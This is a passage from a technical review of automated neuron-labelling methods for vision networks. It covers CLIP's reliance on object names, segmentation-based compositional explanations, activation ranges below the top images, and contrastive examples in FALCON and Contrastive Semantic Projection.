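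*Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (2022) trained linear classifiers to recognise combinations of an attribute and an object from scores for the individual concepts, then checked whether the concepts with the largest weights were the right ones. They were right for 99.5% of attributes and 99.8% of objects when the inputs were true concept labels, and for 34.3% and 68.5% when the inputs were CLIP's scores. On a dataset of bird species with several attributes each, the attributes were right 96.5% of the time with true labels and 37.6% with CLIP's scores.

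CLIP can appear to do much better than this when the text includes the object's name. *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (Zang, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a California gull. When each description began with a bird's name, CLIP ranked accurate ones highest, including one about a grey back and wings. But when Zang and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the names, CLIP still ranked texts beginning with "California Gull" highest, even though the descriptions were now wrong. Without names, its top-ranked descriptions were either wrong or, like "a nocturnal bird", about something a photograph can't show.

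Classification accuracy depended mostly on the names. Across nine datasets, shuffling the descriptions left accuracy about the same, while removing the names lowered it significantly.

A neuron's label can go wrong in the same way if the candidates are phrases. "Zebra with black and white stripes" may score well for a set of zebra pictures because of the word "zebra", and a reader would wrongly take the score as evidence about stripes. A check based on Zang and colleagues' control is to score "zebra with brown spots" on the same pictures. If it scores nearly as high, the original score is weak evidence about the pattern.

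Zang and colleagues argue that studies finding that CLIP fails to learn visual concepts often used poor wording, such as "crested head pattern", a term chosen by bird experts. Their method collects descriptions that apply to many objects, such as "spiky", from a set of three million captioned images. It keeps those for which CLIP's output for the image agrees with a language model's output for the caption, then fine-tunes CLIP's final layers. Tests on the nine datasets, including human evaluations, supported the resulting concepts.

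The fine-tuning makes this weaker evidence about the original CLIP. During fine-tuning, CLIP first identifies the object, and a language model then supplies the properties that kind of object should have. If the fine-tuned model learns to label every gull as having yellow legs, it may do so even when the legs are under water. For a neuron that responds to yellow legs, those pictures would produce the kind of mistake that removing the name was meant to prevent.

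### Networks trained on other kinds of image

A labelling model can name only the visual distinctions it can detect. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified CLIP correctly classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of everyday things, but only 54.1% of EuroSAT, which contains satellite images. The satellite-image network that Bai and colleagues labelled is about 95% accurate. Its neurons probably rely on differences that CLIP barely detects, and a longer word list would not help CLIP detect them. However, some of CLIP's errors on EuroSAT may come from the wording of the class names, so its score may understate what it can detect.

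La Rosa and Gilpin provide more direct evidence from a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. Their method gets its concept masks from a segmentation model, and they compared several. Two of these, Mask2Former and OpenSeed, had the same image backbone and were both trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Mask2Former could use only COCO's categories, but OpenSeed could use any words, so they gave it the same detailed list of bird species, parts and colours as CAT-Seg, the model in their main experiments.

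These are the averages for each neuron's highest activation range, with recall and precision counted in pixels instead of images.

| Segmentation model | Available concepts | IoU | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | COCO categories | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |
| OpenSeed | Detailed bird list | 0.042 | 0.170 | 0.060 |
| CAT-Seg | Detailed bird list | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

Mask2Former's labels were mostly general, such as "bird" or "animal". A label like that covers most of the activated pixels, but almost none of the other bird pixels activate the neuron. A better word list raised the overlap from 0.029 to 0.042, and changing the model raised it further to 0.077. This suggests that the model matters more than the list here. The comparison isn't clean, because the models also differ in design and La Rosa and Gilpin had refined the bird list for CAT-Seg. Still, three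 other models with the same list scored between 0.059 and 0.068, well above OpenSeed.

La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to judge labels against images that showed only the activated regions. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the level of detail in Mask2Former's labels, such as "bird", at 3.22. This was surprisingly close to the 3.27 for CAT-Seg's labels, given that the visible regions often contained just a head or a wing. Participants did recognise that "bird" is of little use for telling species apart, rating its relevance at 2.59, compared with 4.30 for CAT-Seg's labels. People checking the top images may therefore not notice when a labelling model identifies only the broad category.

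### When the right word is missing

On everyday scenes, where segmentation models work well, La Rosa and Gilpin could compare their labels with labels from masks that people drew. They used a scene-classifying ResNet-18 and the photographs in ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined 150 kinds of object and surface. They gave the segmentation model the same 150 names, and it drew its own masks.

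The rest of the procedure was the same for both sets of masks. It searched each of five activation ranges for the best-fitting formula of up to three concepts. The results are averages over 512 neurons.

| Activation range | IoU with human masks | IoU with model masks | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| Middle | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
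| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

Replacing the masks hardly affects the scores, but it changes nearly half of the concepts in the highest activation range, which most labelling methods rely on. Two different labels can evidently fit a neuron about equally well, so a good average score doesn't show that the individual labels are right. The greater agreement in the lowest activation range is less reassuring than it looks, because searches there often end in default labels, and the two versions may differ only in whether they include "building" or "person".

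Some differences in the highest range are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin found these easy to spot by looking at the images. More often, the human masks and the model's masks led to different names for related things. One neuron was named a "CD player" detector with the human masks and a "video player" detector with the model's. In other cases, a neuron's images shared a visual pattern that had no name on the list, and the two sets of masks led to different substitutes.

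To estimate how common these cases are, La Rosa and Gilpin looked up the mismatched concepts in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. They merged concepts that shared a reasonably specific broader term, then repeated the analysis. After three rounds, the list shrank from 150 concepts to 101. They sorted the remaining mismatches by how often the two concepts occurred together in the images the label was based on.

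| Relation between the mismatched concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet has a suitable broader term | 4% |
| Together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| Together in more than 50% | 17% |
| Together less often, or never | 19% |

La Rosa and Gilpin treat the first two groups as differences in level of detail and attribute the other two to the limits of the concept list. The second group includes pairs such as "mountain" and "hill", for which this seems right. It also includes "traffic light" and "road", which are different things that appear in the same photographs, and a neuron that detects one does not necessarily detect the other. Differences in level of detail may therefore account for less than 12% of the concepts.

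If a label is poor because the concept list lacks the right words, adding them should help. One neuron seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but ADE20K has no category for either, so the search had returned "trade name", with an intersection over union of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and ran the segmentation model again. The new concepts then appeared in the label, and the score rose. CLIP-Dissect's labels had improved for a similar reason when its word list contained the class names.

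The user can change only the list and cannot force a label onto the neuron. If "shop" had overlapped the activations less than "trade name" did, the search would not have selected it. A higher score is still fairly weak evidence, because a longer list tends to produce a better fit even by chance. Checking the new label on images not used in the search would be a stronger test.

Adding a word can also disturb the other labels. The segmentation model must give every pixel one concept from the list, so anything the list doesn't cover ends up in the mask of some other concept. A new word removes some of these errors but changes how the model divides up the remaining pixels. In La Rosa and Gilpin's experiments, this mostly affected the AND NOT parts of the formulas. They recommend keeping levels of detail in separate lists, because if a list contains both "animal" and "cat", every cat has two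 correct labels and the model can use only one. They also got better masks with more specific wording, such as "bird's wing" instead of "wing".

Disagreements over visual patterns are harder to fix. Most of the segmentation models were trained on words in fixed phrases such as "a photo of a ...", which suit objects but sound odd with textures. A user can add "diagonal stripes" to the list, but the model may not find them. Some patterns have no short name, so even a perfect segmentation model would lack the label it needs to find them.

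Using a better segmentation model made little difference to the scores on ordinary scenes. Across five models, the average overlap in the highest activation range was between 0.064 and 0.082, compared with 0.070 for human masks. Participants also rated the labels from human and model masks about equally. Many of the mismatches may therefore be two acceptable descriptions, and where one is wrong, the error could come from the human annotation.

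### Naming the most prominent thing

CLIP summarises a whole picture in one vector. If the picture shows a cat on a sofa and the cushions take up more space than the cat, a label based on that vector may describe the cushions, even if the neurons that recognised the cat did not respond to them. GPT-4o made this kind of error in Xu and colleagues' experiment when it was given plain photographs of rooms and missed the lamps. The shading corrected the error.

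Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, make this criticism of Text2Concept, which translates a classifier's whole feature vector into CLIP's space. Text2Concept gave the explanation "cushions" for a picture that the classifier recognised as a cat, and "sedan shape" for a street scene that it classified as "person".

Their own method, TEXTER, tries to isolate what drove the prediction before any text comes in. It first estimates how much each neuron contributed to the score F_c for the predicted class c. If the neuron's activation for the image is z_j, its contribution is

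s_j = z_j × (average of ∂F_c/∂z_j as all the activations rise from zero to their actual values).

A neuron with an activation of 4 and an average slope of 0.5 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A neuron that responds strongly to cushions but has no effect on the cat score has a slope of 0, so it contributes nothing. TEXTER keeps the six neurons with the largest contributions and generates an artificial image that activates them as strongly as possible. It passes this image through the classifier and maps the result into CLIP's space, as Text2Concept does. It then selects the closest of about 130 candidate descriptions. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

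The artificial images do preserve much of what the classifier uses. A ResNet-50 assigned 92% of them to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. For a vision transformer, the figure was 11% when TEXTER used the network's own neurons and 99% when it used sparse-autoencoder features. Ordinary transformer neurons seem to respond to too many different things for six of them to represent one class.

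The evidence that TEXTER's text is better is less convincing. On the ResNet-50, its descriptions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.227, compared with 0.207 for Text2Concept and 0.205 for descriptions picked at random. But Yamauchi and colleagues measured similarity to TEXTER's own artificial images, which TEXTER's descriptions were chosen to match and Text2Concept never used. The result shows that TEXTER describes its own images reasonably well, but the case against describing whole pictures depends more on the examples.

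An artificial image also shows what would activate the neurons most, which may not be what activated them in the photograph. In another example, a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER's explanation included "slender antennae", although the photograph showed none. The words describe what would activate those neurons most. From looking at the photograph, Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the classifier had taken twig-like fragments in the background for insect limbs.

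Labeling a single neuron from many of its top-activating images keeps incidental objects, such as cushions, out of the label if they appear in only a few of the images. It does not keep "cat" out of the label for a neuron that responds to whiskers, because every image with whiskers also shows a cat. Cropping the images to the region that activates the neuron helps with this problem, as does comparing them with similar images that barely activate it.

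### Errors that would remain with a perfect model

A perfect vision-language model would always judge correctly whether a description applies to an image. It would assign colours to the right shapes, recognise stripes without the help of the word "zebra" and interpret every specialised term on the list correctly. Human masks come fairly close to this for ADE20K's 150 concepts, but even with them the best formulas had an average overlap of only 0.070 with the neurons' highest activations. Errors by the labelling model therefore cannot be the main reason for the low overlap. The short list of concepts lowers it, and so do the coarse activation maps of a ResNet-18, because their enlarged edges rarely follow the outline of an object.

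A perfect model also couldn't separate descriptions that are true of the same pictures. If every top-activating image shows a zebra, then "zebra", "black and white stripes" and "striped animal" apply to all of them. Any score based only on those images and the model's yes-or-no answers must be the same for all three labels, so the choice depends on the text prior. To tell the labels apart, a method needs the neuron's responses to a probing set that includes images for which the answers differ, such as a striped shirt or a close-up of a zebra's hoof.

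Even perfect recognition would not help if the probing images were wrong for the network. The bird classifier's training photographs contained no pool tables, but when La Rosa and Gilpin probed the classifier with ADE20K's photographs and human-drawn masks, the best-fitting labels in the highest range included "pool table", with an overlap of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The average for that range was 0.052, so these labels were excellent by the usual measure, and the people who drew the masks had presumably identified the pool tables correctly. Like the "fishing" labels on the satellite-image network, these labels describe only the unfamiliar pictures that activated the neuron, not what it responds to in a bird.

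## What neurons respond to below their highest activations

In an appendix to the CLIP-Dissect paper, Oikarinen and Weng examined how well their labels fit at lower activations. They took the most interpretable neurons of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the probing set by activation. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple properties held up better than those for objects and scenes.

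CLIP chose these labels, and Oikarinen and Weng judged the images by eye, without a score. They also think the result is partly to be expected, because the probing set has few images of each complex concept. The ImageNet validation set, for example, has 50,000 images but only 50 of each class. Even if a neuron detects one class perfectly and ranks all 50 of its images first, they make up only 10% of the neuron's top 1% of images and 2% of its top 5%. There are thousands of red pictures, so a neuron that responds to red can fill much more of both ranges.

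The size of the drop in activation after the fiftieth image therefore matters, and percentiles don't show it. A drop from 8 to 0.1 means the probing set has no more images of the neuron's concept, while a drop from 8 to 7 means the neuron responds almost as strongly to something the label leaves out.

### A separate label for each activation range

La Rosa and colleagues group the activation values instead of ranking the images. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, collects a neuron's non-zero values at every position in every image and sorts them into five clusters with k-means, which puts each value in the cluster with the nearest average. Because the values are single numbers, the clusters form neighbouring intervals, and the smallest and largest values in each cluster are the limits of an activation range. They preferred this to fixed percentiles, which can split the responses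 to one concept, such as a car, between two ranges.

For each range, the method marks the pixels where the neuron's activation falls within it, then searches for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest intersection over union with those pixels. When the range is the top 0.5% of activations, this is the method of Mu and Andreas. The method uses no vision-language model. Its concepts and masks come from human annotations, which include colours and scenes as well as objects.

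Five searches per neuron would have been too slow with the older program, which took over an hour for one search. La Rosa and colleagues first use the sizes and outlines of the masks to estimate each formula's overlap, without ever underestimating it. The program skips any formula whose estimate is below the best score so far, which cannot discard the best formula among those the search considers. The average number of formulas that needed an exact score fell from 39,656 to 129, and the time fell to under two minutes.

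Five ranges seem to be enough for this method. With more, the search mostly repeated labels across ranges, and fewer than about 30% were new.

### Default labels and activations near zero

The lowest ranges often get default labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey". This table shows how often that happened in 128 randomly chosen neurons of each network, and the average overlap of the labels in each range.

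| Activation range | ResNet-18: default labels | ResNet-18: IoU | DenseNet161: default labels | DenseNet161: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 0.27 | 5% | 0.14 |
| Second | 37% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.26 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.26 |
| Fourth | 0% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.20 |
| Highest | 0% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.11 |

La Rosa and colleagues write that the second range in ResNet-18 gets a default label about half the time, but the figure in their table is 37%.

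Every activation range in an untrained network gets a label of this kind, so the search evidently returns such labels even when the neuron has not been trained to detect anything. La Rosa and colleagues call ranges with these labels unspecialised, and suggest that the neuron either recognises nothing specific at those values or ignores what is there.

The default labels are associated with activations near zero rather than with the lowest-ranked activations. In DenseNet161, where the layer has no ReLU, they are most common in the middle range, which contains the values near zero.

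A few ranges had labels that began with a default part and ended with a specific concept. These labels made up at most 3% of any range in ResNet-18 but 17% of the fourth range in DenseNet161. La Rosa and colleagues suspect they appear when the clustering puts a boundary in the wrong place.

### Why the least informative labels score best

In both networks, the activation ranges with the most default labels also have the highest overlap scores. In ResNet-18, the lowest range averages 0.27 and the highest 0.09. The lowest range also scores best in AlexNet (0.25 against 0.06) and VGG-16 (0.16 against 0.05).

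Large areas overlap a great deal by chance. Suppose an activation range covers 34% of all pixels, a label covers 54%, and the two are unrelated. By chance, 54% of the pixels in the range would satisfy the label, and 34% of the label's pixels would lie in the range. The overlap would be

(0.34 × 0.54) / (0.34 + 0.54 − 0.34 × 0.54) ≈ 0.26.

In the lowest ranges of ResNet-18, average recall was 0.54, precision 0.34 and overlap 0.27, with recall and precision again counted in pixels. If the label covered about 54% of all pixels and the range about 34%, chance alone would produce roughly these figures. In the highest range, precision was 0.18. Chance could explain that only if the range covered 18% of all pixels, and a neuron's highest values are normally much rarer.

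The same arithmetic keeps small concepts from becoming labels for the lowest range. If lamps cover 2% of all pixels, and all of those pixels lie in a range that covers 34%, the overlap score is only 0.02/0.34, or about 0.06. A union of colours would still score higher, so a neuron could respond weakly but reliably to lamps and still get a default label.

La Rosa and colleagues argue that size does not explain their labels. They labelled 100 neurons using the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activation values, then using the same percentages from the bottom, starting just above zero. Wider ranges at the top produced more colour labels and fewer object labels, although colours and objects have masks of similar average size. Top and bottom ranges of equal size also produced different kinds of label.

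Comparing equal ranges gives good evidence that strong and weak activations occur in different parts of images, because the search had the same number of pixels to match in each range. The argument from average mask size is weaker. If the average includes only the pictures where a concept occurs, the masks for black and for a particular object can have the same average size, but black covers far more of the dataset because it appears in almost every picture and the object appears in few.

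Other measures also favour broad labels. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) notes that neurons have activations in the lowest range in almost all images that match the label, and suggests that they rarely do in images that don't match. But nearly every image contains black, blue or grey, so there are hardly any non-matching images to check. A separate test hides everything except the labelled parts of an image and measures how similar the neuron's activations remain, with 1 as the maximum. This favours labels that cover most of an image, because they leave most of it visible. The lowest range scored 0.64 and the highest 0.58.

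### Progressive specialisation

Between the ranges with default labels and the highest activations, ResNet-18's labels tend to become more specific as activation rises, going from general concepts such as "building" or "sky" to more complex objects. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialisation and report it for layers with a ReLU. One neuron seems to recognise streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises.

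The pattern also appears within single images. Lower activations tend to occur around the object that produces the highest ones, so a neuron that responds strongly to a car might respond weakly to the road beside it.

Part of this could come from the way the activation maps are enlarged. ResNet-18's last layer produces a coarse grid, which the method must stretch to the size of the masks. If it interpolates, as Network Dissection does, the pixels between a value of 10 and a value of 0 get values such as 8, 6, 4 and 2, which the neuron never produced. These pixels lie around the car, where the search may match them to "road" or "building". Repeating the analysis on the original grid would show how much of the pattern remains.

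Other neurons get labels that don't form a progression, such as one labeled "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic when they considered every range. The rest had related labels throughout. Mu and Andreas had looked only at the highest activations and found 31% to be polysemantic.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because five labels of up to three concepts each can include 15 concepts, which gives many more chances for an unrelated one to appear than a single label does. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the judgement is subjective. It isn't clear how they treated default labels, which hardly count as evidence of another meaning.

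### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Weak activations might not matter much if the network ignored them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this by setting the neurons of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time. For every ImageNet validation image, they measured the neuron's impact:

impact(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2.

Here ΔAcc(x) is how much the neuron changes accuracy on image x, and ΔL(x) is how much it changes the loss, a measure of error that also accounts for the network's confidence. Both are fractions of the network's total over all images. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by activation and calculated how much of the total impact came from the top ones, ignoring whether the neuron helped or harmed the prediction.

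| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

CLIP-Dissect bases its labels on the 100 images that activate a neuron most, which account for only 1.5% of the neuron's effect on the network's predictions. MILAN uses 15, which account for about 0.25%. The half of the images with the lowest activations accounts for more than 22%. The top 100 still have nearly eight times their proportional share of the effect, and ten times in the last group of layers.

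This measurement uses no labels, so a vision-language model's errors can't affect it, but it can't show that weak activations carry a concept. A neuron with a value of 0.3 for every image would give no information about which image was shown, yet removing it could change every prediction. The effect of removing a neuron's weak activations also depends on how certain the network was, because a small change can reverse a close decision between two classes, while a larger one may not change the prediction for an easy image.

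La Rosa and colleagues found something similar when they masked one activation range at a time in ResNet-18's last layer and counted how many predictions changed.

| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Lowest range | 9.7% |
| Second range | 12.9% |
| Middle range | 12.3% |
| Fourth range | 11.6% |
| Highest range | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% of values | 12.9% |

They conclude that the network uses the full spectrum of activations. The lowest range had the smallest effect, which fits its default labels, but the effect was still substantial. These figures compare whole ranges, and the lowest range almost certainly contains many times more values than the top 0.5%, so each of its values probably matters far less.

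### How poorly the top predicts the rest

Oikarinen and Weng also divided individual neurons' activation ranges, from zero to each neuron's maximum, into eight equal intervals. They used ImageNet's class labels, including broader categories, to identify what the images in each interval showed. One ResNet-50 neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations many of its images showed dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the most strongly activating images missed the dogs. Another neuron responded to birds throughout its range, but the kinds of birds varied with activation strength.

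People supplied these class labels, so the dogs are not a vision-language model's mistake. There may still be a visual connection, since some dog breeds are often photographed in snow, which an ImageNet label for the animal wouldn't mention. These examples were also selected, so they can't show how common such neurons are.

The average scores cover many more neurons. Oikarinen and Weng took labels from three methods that focus on the highest activations and calculated the labels' simulation scores on images from the whole activation range, using SigLIP to predict the activations.

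| Method | Source of the label | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP and a word list | 0.187 | 0.221 |
| Network Dissection | Human-drawn masks | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| MILAN | Captioner trained on human descriptions | 0.092 | 0.156 |

A correlation of 0.187 accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in activation. In one large vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect scored only 0.055. Labels that combine several weighted concepts and are fitted to the whole range of activations scored higher, at 0.377 on the ResNet-50, so the low scores are not entirely due to SigLIP or to neurons that can't be described.

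In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. The score is

1 − (change in loss with predicted activations) / (change in loss with the neuron's average activation),

with the size of each change added up over the test images. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a label no more useful than the neuron's average scores 0. On the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022, Network Dissection 0.017 and MILAN 0.014. Knowing the label was therefore hardly better than knowing the average. Using the average as a baseline also removes any constant effect, which the earlier impact measurement had included.

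### Scoring each activation range separately

A score for the whole activation range can be high even when the label fails at low activations. In the earlier example of a neuron that responds to pets, the label "dog" had a correlation of 0.82, although it doesn't account for cats activating the neuron more than cars do. A low score is also ambiguous, because the label may already fail near the highest activations.

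Scoring each range separately avoids this. One way is to give each range its own label, as La Rosa and colleagues do. That shows whether some formula fits the weak activations, but not whether the label from the highest activations fits them too. La Rosa and Gilpin's scores were also highest in the lowest range, whether people or a model drew the masks.

The other way is to keep the label from the top images and test it on each lower range. CLIP-Dissect's appendix does this informally. A numerical version would compare images that match the label with images that don't, within one narrow range of activations at a time. Each range would need enough matching images for a meaningful comparison.

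People have trouble understanding lower activations even without labels, so a bad label can't be the cause of this difficulty. Oikarinen and Weng cite an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people could often understand the highest activations, but the task quickly became harder as it covered more of the activation range.

Language models give some related evidence. Bills and colleagues found that most labels for language-model neurons scored close to zero when tested on random text by replacing the neurons' activations. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) summarise their earlier studies of neurons in the first two layers of GPT2-XL. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest average activation and measured how similar the tokens were in meaning by comparing the vectors that represent them at the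 model's input.

Tokens became more similar as activation increased. Further down the list, tokens with almost equal activations were often unrelated. All of them were among the neuron's 100 strongest, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the studies cover only the upper end of the activation range. They also did not score any labels. But they suggest, as CLIP-Dissect's images did, that the shared theme can weaken well before activations become low.

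Pichat and colleagues found that a neuron's groups of related tokens had overlapping activation ranges. They describe a 2025 study by Haider and colleagues in which each concept had a distinct range, with little overlap. The two studies used different inputs and defined concepts differently, so both could be right about their own data. If overlap is typical, a label for each range would still mix several concepts.

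### Wrong label, several meanings or no concept

A label that fits a neuron's top images but not the weaker ones may be wrong. For example, a vision-language model may have chosen "bus" for a neuron that responds to large windows, so that its weak activations for houses only look unrelated. This kind of mistake probably explains some of the mismatches in CLIP-Dissect's appendix, but it can't explain them all, because the same problem appears when people provide the labels. Network Dissection's labels, which come from human-annotated masks, predicted activations even less well than CLIP-Dissect's, although using SigLIP to judge the labels may have biased the comparison towards words chosen by CLIP.

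| Evidence | Labels or annotations used |
|---|---|
| Images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% | Vision-language labels, judged by eye |
| Default labels and progressive specialisation | Human annotations |
| Neuron that responds to snow and dogs | Human class labels |
| Share of impact from top images | None |
| Simulation scores over the whole range | Both kinds of label, with SigLIP predicting the activations |
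| Similarity of tokens in GPT2-XL | None |

Another possibility is that the neuron has several meanings. The snow and dog neuron is a plausible case, and so is the one with "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park". But a change in the images doesn't require a change in what the neuron computes. Consider a neuron that adds 4 for yellow, 3 for wheels and 3 for windows:

| Image | Properties present | Activation |
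|---|---|---|
| Yellow school bus | Yellow, wheels, windows | 10 |
| White ambulance | Wheels, windows | 6 |
| Lemon | Yellow | 4 |
| House | Windows | 3 |

The top images would all be school buses, and a label taken from them would fit perfectly. Searches in successively lower activation ranges might return "school bus", then "vehicle", then a mixture of fruit and buildings. The neuron applies the same sum throughout, even though the results look like progressive specialisation at the top and polysemanticity below. Pichat and colleagues propose a similar explanation for GPT2-XL, in which the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly belong to several of the categories it draws on at once, while weaker tokens belong to only one.

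Weak activations may also have no concept to name. The default labels support this best for values close to zero, especially since these labels move to the middle range in DenseNet161. The evidence is much weaker for moderately low activations, because 63% of the second-lowest ranges and 99% of the middle ranges in ResNet-18 got non-default labels. Even near zero, the search could have missed a small concept because it is biased toward large areas.

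A shuffled control would help to separate a weak response from no response. For one activation range, researchers could find the best formula on half of the images and measure its overlap on the other half. They could then repeat this after randomly reassigning the neuron's activation maps to different images. The range would cover as many pixels as before, so a broad label would gain the same advantage from its size. If the real maps gave a higher overlap on the unseen images than the shuffled ones, the weak activations would have to carry some information about what the images show, even if the best formula were only "black OR blue OR grey".

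## Using weakly activating images as a contrast

If all of a neuron's top-activating images show a cat in a carton, we can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to the cat or to the carton. If a picture of a similar cat without a carton barely activates the neuron, a cat alone isn't enough to activate it strongly, and "carton" becomes the more likely label. Such a picture is a contrastive example, meaning one that resembles a top-activating image but activates the neuron weakly.

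The neuron might still respond only when the cat and the carton appear together. Testing this requires an image of an empty carton, and the methods that use contrastive examples don't include a search for one.

### FALCON: deleting shared words

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, used contrastive examples to delete words from a label. Their method, FALCON, collects the images on which a neuron exceeds a high threshold and crops each one to the region behind the response. CLIP then finds the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. FALCON extracts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from these captions and gives each word w the score

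score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C_w(q, p),

where n is the number of crops. C_w(q, p) is the CLIP similarity between crop q and its caption p if the caption contains w, and 0 if it doesn't. A word scores well if most crops have a closely matching caption that includes it.

FALCON then looks for images that the network represents much like the strongly activating ones, apart from the neuron in question. The neuron's value must be below its average, and the other neurons' values must have a dot product of at least 0.7 with their average over the strongly activating images. FALCON captions these images too, and deletes from the label any word that appears in these captions.

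In one example, the highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). FALCON deleted the top two because the contrastive examples also produced them. The remaining four describe the komondor, a breed whose coat hangs in cords.

Deleting a word is a crude correction because it can make the label too broad. If the neuron responded only to white corded coats, FALCON would still delete "white", and the label would wrongly suggest that a black corded coat activates the neuron just as strongly. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* similarly objects that a word can be partly relevant, and that removing it may make the rest of the label less accurate.

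### The 20% figure and groups of neurons

Kalibhat and colleagues write that single neurons can explain less than 20% of a network's representation. The figure is based on how many neurons exceed FALCON's threshold on more than ten of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They set the threshold at 16 standard deviations above the mean of all the values in the layer. These are the shares for seven versions of ResNet-50, all but the first trained without class labels:

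| Training method | Neurons that pass |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.68% |
| SwaV | 6.00% |
| SimSiam | 8.00% |
| DINO | 16.66% |
| MoCo | 17.70% |
| SimCLR | 21.92% |
| BYOL | 25.63% |

The average is about 14%, and two of the networks are above 20%. More importantly, the test counts strong activations and doesn't check whether the images have anything in common. Some neurons passed even though their images had no visible theme, and more would pass with a lower threshold. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons have a nameable concept.

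To cover more of the network, Kalibhat and colleagues looked at groups of neurons. For each image, their program records which neurons exceed the threshold, then groups images that have the same set of neurons. It keeps a group of images if there are more than ten and their average CLIP similarity is high enough. In the DINO network, one neuron responded to fly agaric mushrooms and coral, and another to rockets and morels. The images that strongly activated both showed only morels. The images that strongly activated the first neuron and a different one showed coral reefs.

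A group's label describes what happens when its neurons are active together, so it can't replace a label for either neuron alone. CLIP is also used to decide which groups have a theme.

The evidence for FALCON is mixed. In a study of 115 neurons, raters chose its words as the best description 86.4% of the time, compared with 13.5% for MILAN and 0.1% for Network Dissection. But Kalibhat and colleagues asked the raters which words best described the strongly activating images and not the weakly activating ones, which is what FALCON's deletion step aims for. In *CoSy*, FALCON's labels for a ResNet-18 had an AUC of about 0.5 on generated images, no better than chance. That test used randomly chosen neurons, but FALCON is meant only for the few that pass its threshold. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also note this restriction in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*. Neither result isolates the effect of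 the contrastive examples.

### Pairing each strong image with a weak one

*Contrastive Semantic Projection*, published in April 2026, applies the idea to single neurons without FALCON's threshold. Its method, CSP, extends SemanticLens, which averages the CLIP vectors of a neuron's top images and picks the nearest word. CSP pairs every top-activating image x⁺ with a contrastive example,

x⁻ = the image x with the highest φ(x⁺) · φ(x), among those with a(x) < μ,

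where φ(x) is the image's CLIP vector, scaled to length one, a(x) is the neuron's activation and μ is its mean activation over the probing set. In other words, CSP searches the below-average images for the one that CLIP considers most similar to x⁺.

FALCON measures similarity with the network's own neurons, but CSP uses CLIP. CSP sets no minimum similarity, so it always finds a contrastive example, even if the closest match is poor. Several top images can also share the same contrastive example.

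The mean is a loose cutoff for low activation. A sparse-autoencoder feature that activates on very few images has a mean close to zero, so most of its contrastive examples probably don't activate it at all. A convolutional channel that responds to many images has a higher mean, and an image just below it may still produce a noticeable response. CSP treats both kinds of images as lacking the neuron's concept.

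### Contrastive prompting

Contrastive examples can also help a generative vision-language model write the candidate labels. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, the model receives a three-by-three grid of top-activating images and a second grid of their contrastive examples. It must name exactly three concepts, of at most four words each, that appear in every image in the first grid and are absent from the second. With the ordinary prompt, the model receives only the first grid and must name what its images share.

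The researchers compared the two prompts on the 200 most active features of a sparse autoencoder they had trained on CLIP's representations of everyday photographs. They used several sizes of InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, two families of generative vision-language models. With contrastive examples, the average label grew from 10.7 to 13.1 characters, and the number of distinct labels rose from 390 to 529 out of 600.

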